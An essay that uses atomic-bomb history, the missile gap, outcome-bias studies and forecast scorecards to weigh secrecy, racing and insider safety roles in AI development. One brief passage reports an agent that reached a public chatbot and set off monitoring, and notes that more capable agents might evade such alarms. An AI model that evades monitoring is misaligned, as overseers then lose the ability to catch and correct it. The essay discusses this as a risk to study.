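Another secret lasted only weeks. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, whose atoms could also be split. He didn't realize this was the easiest route to a bomb, but Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process without noticing its significance. In July the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element.

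### What Soviet physicists learned from the silence

Breit's censorship alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that America had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. A review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in *The New York Review of Books* says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have been enough.

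The Soviet government had better evidence by then. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway says that in October 1941 a spy had passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after also hearing about German work.

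Soviet physicists had also learned from foreign papers while these were available, before Flerov drew an inference from their disappearance. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the physicist Maslov (1941) based his case for military research on recent papers, most of them from abroad. Two of his colleagues used a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium.

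Espionage provided much more detail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in June 1945. Their first bomb, tested in August 1949, copied that design. But stolen information can mislead. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that Soviet scientists tried in vain until early 1954 to make one of them work.

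Secrecy did work against Germany, the enemy Szilard feared most, which learned very little about the Allied bomb project. After Germany's defeat, the Allies held Heisenberg and other German physicists in an English country house and secretly recorded their conversations. When the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. The Soviet Union, though an ally, had learned a great deal through well-placed spies. Two weeks after Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, Stalin made building one his highest priority.

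### A race against a rival that had dropped out

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses this history to warn people who worry about AI. The physicists who called for an American bomb believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided in 1942, when the American project had barely started, not to make a serious attempt. It expected a bomb to come too late for the war and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project went on to take 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year.

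Belfield says that Hitler made the decision in June 1942, which simplifies what happened. The German army had concluded in February that the work wouldn't decide the war and had handed it to a civilian ministry. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer doubted the physicists were serious. They continued to work on a reactor until 1945, but nobody in Germany built the factories that a bomb required.

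The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, which could have destroyed most of America's bombers in a surprise attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the Soviets had four, and the Americans had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had spent years countering an illusory threat and made the world less safe.

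Belfield thinks these races brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. The first figure is a guess that depends on how inevitable the bomb was. Physicists in several countries had seen the possibility, and Britain decided to build a bomb in 1941, before America committed itself, so somebody would very likely have built one eventually. But Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, even after working with the Americans during the war. The Soviet project grew from no more than about a thousand people in early 1945, before Hiroshima, to more than 600,000 by 1951. The claim that the race would have happened anyway is therefore strong on whether nuclear weapons would have been built, but weak on when.

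The hydrogen bomb fits the critics' case better, because the rival program was real this time but its speed depended partly on what the Americans did. After the Soviet test of 1949, supporters of the new weapon argued that the Soviets might already be ahead. President Truman approved it in January 1950, against the advice of a committee of leading scientists. Holloway reports that American work had prompted the Soviets' interest, and that Truman's decision and two American tests made them hurry.

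One of Belfield's readers pointed out that two cases cannot show how often countries wrongly believe they are in a race. Belfield replied that he was offering cautionary tales, not an estimate of how common such mistakes are. Countries can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

### When preparing stopped being prudent

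Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to support the project, given what they knew. Fission had been discovered in Germany, which had some of the world's best physicists. By October 1939, universities across Germany were working on chain reactions and bombs, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In March 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugees in Britain, told the government that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon. They thought the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of using another, so Britain should start building one at once, even if it never meant to attack with it.

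The first steps were also cheap. In a 1939 letter that Szilard helped to write, Albert Einstein asked President Roosevelt to stay in touch with the physicists, secure uranium and help fund research. Columbia received $6,000. Preparations this modest are easy to justify even if the danger is unlikely.

The full project needed a stronger justification. Let $p$ be the chance of a German bomb, $H$ the harm an Allied bomb would prevent in that case, and $C$ the harm from bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The project was worthwhile when

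$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose $H$ was twenty times $C$. Then $p$ had to be above 5%, and a reasonable person in 1942 could have believed it was. The Allies didn't know that Germany had just scaled back its program, because Germany kept that secret too.

By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany was working on a bomb on a large scale, though the Americans were less sure. That November an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. After that, fear of Hitler no longer justified the project. Ending the war with Japan might have, but that was a different argument, because Japan had no prospect of a bomb. By then the project was close to success, and almost everyone carried on.

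The physicists had a good reason to start but no plan for what to do if that reason disappeared. I think this is the most serious problem the case raises for the worst-case defense. Ellsberg's colleagues had the same problem. When the new estimate of Soviet missiles arrived in 1961, officials classified it above top secret and the American build-up continued.

### What the insiders changed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. He left in December 1944, once it was clear that there wouldn't be one, and was the only scientist to resign for that reason. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why. Belfield quotes Ellsberg as saying that officials had threatened to deport Rotblat. Rotblat himself later said that he had been accused in a security file of planning to help the Soviets, and that he had let colleagues believe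 he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure didn't slow the bomb or persuade anyone else to leave, and it could hardly have persuaded them when he couldn't explain it.

James Franck, a refugee physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on the condition that he could give his views on the bomb's use to a senior policymaker. In June 1945 he and six colleagues, including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. They also predicted that secrecy would protect America's lead for only a few years.

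Franck took the report to Washington, where the secretary of war was unavailable. The government's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four senior scientists, including Fermi and the Los Alamos director, Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The Franck Report didn't change the decision, although its prediction about secrecy was right.

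Szilard tried again in July with a petition that 70 scientists signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, stopped it from reaching Truman. Most histories instead blame General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and held the petition until August 1, when Truman was abroad and the order to use the bomb had already gone out. The scientists were also divided. In a poll of 150 of them in Chicago, only 15% chose using the bomb in the most militarily effective way, but no alternative had a majority.

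Insiders did change one piece of advice. The four senior scientists recommended telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and the advisory committee came to agree. But Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that a fuller statement might have reduced the mistrust that followed, though he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway.

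The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and helped win civilian control in 1946. Belfield argues that scientists had power over the project because it depended on their advocacy and labor, and that they gave up this power too easily in 1945. But by July 1945 they had almost finished the bomb, and the government no longer needed their agreement.

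### Which lessons carry over to AI

Breit's form of secrecy doesn't carry over well to AI. He could control American fission research because few laboratories did it, few journals published it, and none of the laboratories was selling a product. A modern developer has to show customers what its models can do. Joliot's reason for refusing is even stronger now, since each company would have to trust many commercial rivals to stay silent too.

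Rivals could make an inference like Flerov's if an AI company suddenly stopped releasing models while buying more chips. Missing papers would reveal little, because the leading companies already publish few of their methods. Belfield suggests looking for secret projects by tracking computing power and watching for researchers who "go dark". A rival that wanted a reason to race could use the same methods.

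Espionage could be more damaging in AI than it was with the atomic bomb. The Soviets had a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but they needed four years and an enormous workforce to mine the uranium and produce the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's trained parameters and had enough chips to run it would not face that delay.

The warning about imaginary races applies to governments more than to companies. Commercial developers have real competitors, and anyone can compare their public products. Outsiders can't easily see unreleased models or tell whether a foreign government has started a crash program. Claims about these deserve as much suspicion as Khrushchev's boasts did, especially when they come from a company that is raising money or a government that wants to look strong.

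AI insiders may also never get an equivalent of the Strasbourg papers. The physicists feared one enemy, so a single discovery could remove their reason for working. If one AI developer drops out, several others remain, so an insider who plans to stay until the race ends may never leave. That gives her another reason to decide in advance what would make her leave.

The nuclear case also makes racing look safer than it would be with AI. An atomic bomb doesn't act on its own, so the physicists could reasonably hope that building one first would protect them from Hitler, whereas building an AI first doesn't protect a developer that can't control it. This weakens the worst-case argument for building such a system quickly, but not the argument for studying how to control one.

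AI researchers are freer than the Los Alamos scientists were. They can resign, join a competitor or speak to the press without breaking wartime secrecy laws, although their contracts may restrict what they say. The timing of the Chicago appeals is still a warning to them. Franck secured in advance the right to be heard, but he had no guarantee that officials would consider his advice before they made up their minds. A researcher who wants a say in how a company uses a powerful system should secure both the right to be heard and that guarantee before agreeing to help build it.

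## Why these bets are hard to judge afterwards

The value of hiding a method or hiring a worried researcher depends on what would have happened otherwise, which observers can't see. Historians have studied the atomic scientists for eighty years, using the archives of several governments, and still can't be certain what Germany would have done if Fermi had published his graphite measurement in 1940. People judging secrecy or insider posts in AI have far fewer documents. Medical researchers get around this problem by giving a drug to a randomly chosen half of a large group of patients. That method isn't available here because there are few frontier developers, they make few major decisions, and nobody assigns worried researchers to them at random.

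### When nothing goes wrong

A precaution that works can look unnecessary. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might have failed on January 1, 2000. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They could point to Italy, which had done much less and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that Italy relied less on old computers and benefited from fixes that suppliers had made for other customers. They could also point to failures such as the one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

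People debating whether the Y2K repairs were necessary could look at computers that had not been repaired. But if an insider persuades a company to shelve a dangerous model, nobody sees what the model would have done in public. The company could keep testing it in isolation, but has little commercial reason to.

### Judging a choice by its result

Knowing how a decision turned out also distorts how people judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when they read that the man survived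 and −0.05 when they read that he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most thought it right to consider the outcome, but even the 44 who said it shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Neither experiment included people who learned no outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

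The participants in these experiments knew everything relevant that the physician knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew more than the judge does. OpenAI's directors knew far more about their company in November 2023 than outsiders did, so Altman's return within five days might reflect poor planning or bad luck. Outsiders would need to know what the directors had heard about the staff's loyalties before the vote to tell which. Baron and Hershey also note that people rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A reckless decision that succeeds by luck is therefore likely to escape inquiry.

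### Missing records and interested witnesses

Secrecy also hides its own successes and failures. In 2010 the group now called MIRI decided not to publish an idea because it might be dangerous. Eight years later, a donor who followed the group closely believed the idea was still secret and wondered whether everyone had forgotten it. Nobody can credit MIRI if the idea was dangerous, or criticize it if the idea was useless. Insiders' private efforts are hard to judge for the same reason. An engineer who talks a colleague out of a reckless experiment over lunch leaves no record, and neither does one who tries and fails.

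The people who could fill these gaps usually have a stake in the answer. After 1945, some German physicists suggested that they had never wanted to give Hitler a bomb, which made their failure look like a moral choice. Similarly, AI insiders have reason to believe their years at a company did some good, while people who resigned in protest have reason to believe staying was useless. Testimony is more convincing when it embarrasses the witness, as when Soares admitted that the private project he had been most excited about had largely failed.

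### A plan for something that hasn't happened

No fast takeoff has occurred, so nobody has seen a plan for one succeed or fail as a whole. People can still test parts of such a plan. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm when an agent reached a public chatbot. That is good evidence that the alarm can catch the agents of 2026, but weak evidence about far more capable agents, which might evade it or do irreversible damage before anyone stopped them.

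Waiting to see what happens won't show us much about whether these bets were wise. Baron and Hershey observe that people can use outcomes to correct their probabilities only over a series of similar decisions, and the passage from human-level AI to something far more capable will happen at most once. If a fast takeoff went badly enough, nobody would survive to review the plans. Each year without one is slight evidence that the planners overestimated its likelihood, but a planner who gave it a 10% chance of happening within ten years already expected that it probably wouldn't happen in that time.

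### How much one success should count

The record can still shift a careful observer's opinion, though usually not by much. In the following example, all the figures are invented.

Suppose she starts out 50% confident that insider posts matter, meaning that they change some important decisions. If they do matter, there is a 30% chance that in a given year a company will publicly credit its safety staff with a major decision. If they don't, there is still a 15% chance, because companies like to look responsible. By Bayes's rule, a credited decision changes her odds as follows:

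$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{credited decision} \mid \text{posts matter})}{P(\text{credited decision} \mid \text{posts don't matter})}$$

One such decision doubles her odds from 1:1 to 2:1, raising her confidence to about 67%. A year without one multiplies the original 1:1 odds by 0.70/0.85, lowering her confidence only to about 45%. Credited decisions are uncommon even if insider posts matter, so a year without one shouldn't surprise her.

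Suppose companies often credit their safety staff with decisions they made for other reasons, such as a weak product. The 15% then rises to 25%, and one credited decision raises her confidence only to about 55%. If insiders instead mostly succeed in private, the 30% falls to 18%, and a credited decision again raises her confidence only to about 55%.

| Assumption | Chance of a credited decision if posts matter | Chance if they don't | Confidence after one | Confidence after none |
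|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |
| Companies give undeserved credit | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |
| Insiders mostly succeed in private | 18% | 15% | 55% | 49% |

With the original figures, four credited decisions would take her confidence past 90%. If companies give undeserved credit, she would need 13, and each would have to be independent evidence. Four decisions from one company that habitually praises its safety team might be little more evidence than one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably closer to the second row than the first, since it may also have made commercial sense.

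### Groups that don't publish

Donors had to make this kind of judgment about MIRI after it started keeping most of its results private. One donor had published a yearly review of AI safety research since 2016, comparing each group's output with its budget. For 2018, the reviewer had almost no output from MIRI to compare. The reviewer thought that refusing to fund secret work would push groups to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but that funding it on trust would also reward a group that had found nothing or was fooling itself. After donating to MIRI for many years, the reviewer declined to fund it in 2019 because of its lack of disclosure.

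MIRI reported that its progress in 2019 was slower than it had expected. The reviewer gave this little weight, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how keen a group is to sell itself. A reader replied that a group trying to impress donors would not admit to slow progress. That is a good reason to believe MIRI's bad news, but it doesn't help anyone judge how valuable the remaining work was.

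The reviewer suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. Open Philanthropy had a somewhat similar arrangement. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a group of staff and trusted outside advisers who reviewed and discussed materials that organizations submitted, and whose combined judgments set the size of the grants. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced $2,652,500 over two years, and the following year Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750. The announcements referred readers to earlier assessments for the pros and cons. Other donors could therefore see how much the committee trusted MIRI, but they learned little about what the committee thought of the recent research.

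A researcher whose work MIRI funded proposed the simpler rule of judging a group only by what it publishes and treating its private work like management costs. A donor would support the group if its public work justified the whole budget. This rule is fair to a group that publishes some of its work, but it gives no credit to one that publishes nothing, whether it has wasted its time or prevented a catastrophe.

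Openness wouldn't have settled these disagreements, because people had also disagreed about MIRI's public research. Open Philanthropy reviewed some of it in 2016 and compared it to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Another donor, who knew the work of mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, thought this badly understated what MIRI had done. But both had read at least some of the same public papers, so other people could check their reasons.

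### Why forecasts are easier to grade

A forecast is easier to judge than a strategy because anyone can compare it with events, without working out what would have happened otherwise. AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 and graded the first predictions ten months later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

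| Prediction for 2025 | What the scenario said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company is worth $500 billion | June | By October |
| The leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |

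Even this exercise required judgment. The forecasters averaged their results by category and got between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they thought would then count for too much. One of their published graphs was also wrong. Progress on one measure of coding ability was 66% of the pace on the graph, but 104% of the pace in the model the graph was supposed to show. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project conceded that its low grade for how much AI was speeding up research was arguably too harsh, because it had since lowered its estimate of the starting point. The predictions and results are in a public spreadsheet, so readers can recalculate the score using other choices. The result may also be out of date, since METR later found that progress at Anthropic had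 accelerated.

Other forecasters keep similar records. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue, which was about twice what they expected.

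Some of these forecasts bear directly on the strategies. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of predictions that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024, marks one of them wrong after two years. He had expected secret algorithms to give the United States a lasting lead, but Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The scorecard lists his forecast of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as pending.

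The predictions that matter most to someone planning for the worst case tend to be ones nobody can grade yet. AI Futures Project guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Someone could also predict the exact date of a fast takeoff and still choose a plan that made it more dangerous.

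### Ways to keep score

Planners can turn parts of their strategies into dated predictions. A secretive group could predict that nobody else will publish its method within two years. An insider could predict that her team's tests will delay at least one release before the end of next year. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing misuse. It released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People could disagree about whether the delay was scaremongering or a precaution with little downside, because OpenAI had not said in advance how much misuse would show that the delay was right. Dated predictions would narrow such disagreements, but planners can choose easy ones, and a correct prediction doesn't show that the plan caused the result.

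If people state in advance what would make them give up a strategy, it should be harder for them to keep finding reasons to continue. The physicists at Los Alamos had no such condition when the German threat disappeared. But a simple condition can lead to the wrong decision by chance. Suppose an insider plans to leave if three years pass without a credited decision. With the original figures in the example above, she would leave 34% of the time even if insider posts mattered, and stay 39% of the time even if they didn't. Private evidence could improve her judgment, but outsiders couldn't check it. She could also abandon the condition once it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

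Sealed records would make it harder for people to rewrite their reasons later. Before each major decision, an insider could write down what she recommended and what she thought the company would do without her, then leave a copy with someone outside the company to open after five years. She could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. An old record proved useful in 1992, when Britain released transcripts of the captive German physicists' recorded conversations and historians could compare the men's first reactions to Hiroshima with their later accounts. Heisenberg had at first greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed, which fits ignorance better than deliberate delay, though historians still argue about it.

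Employees of AI companies would need their company's permission to leave confidential records with an outsider, and its lawyers might refuse because a court could demand to see the records. People could cheat by sealing two opposite predictions and opening only the correct one, so they would have to declare how many they had sealed. After a fast takeoff, five years might be far too long to wait.

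An outside evaluator with the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic could right away read the messages behind a delayed release and interview the people who had opposed the delay. That would be much better evidence of insider influence than a press statement. But the company can limit what the evaluator sees or publishes, and an evaluator who wants access again next year has a reason to stay on good terms. Even with every document, the evaluator would have to estimate what the company would have done if its worried staff had never joined.

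Comparing companies can help with that estimate. Researchers could measure how long each company tests its models before and after a prominent safety team leaves, and compare the change with the change at other companies over the same period. If testing became shorter only at the company that lost its team, the team probably mattered. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and cautious people tend to choose cautious companies. Companies also copy each other. An insider might persuade her company to adopt a safeguard that every rival then adopts, and the comparison would show no difference between her company and the rest.
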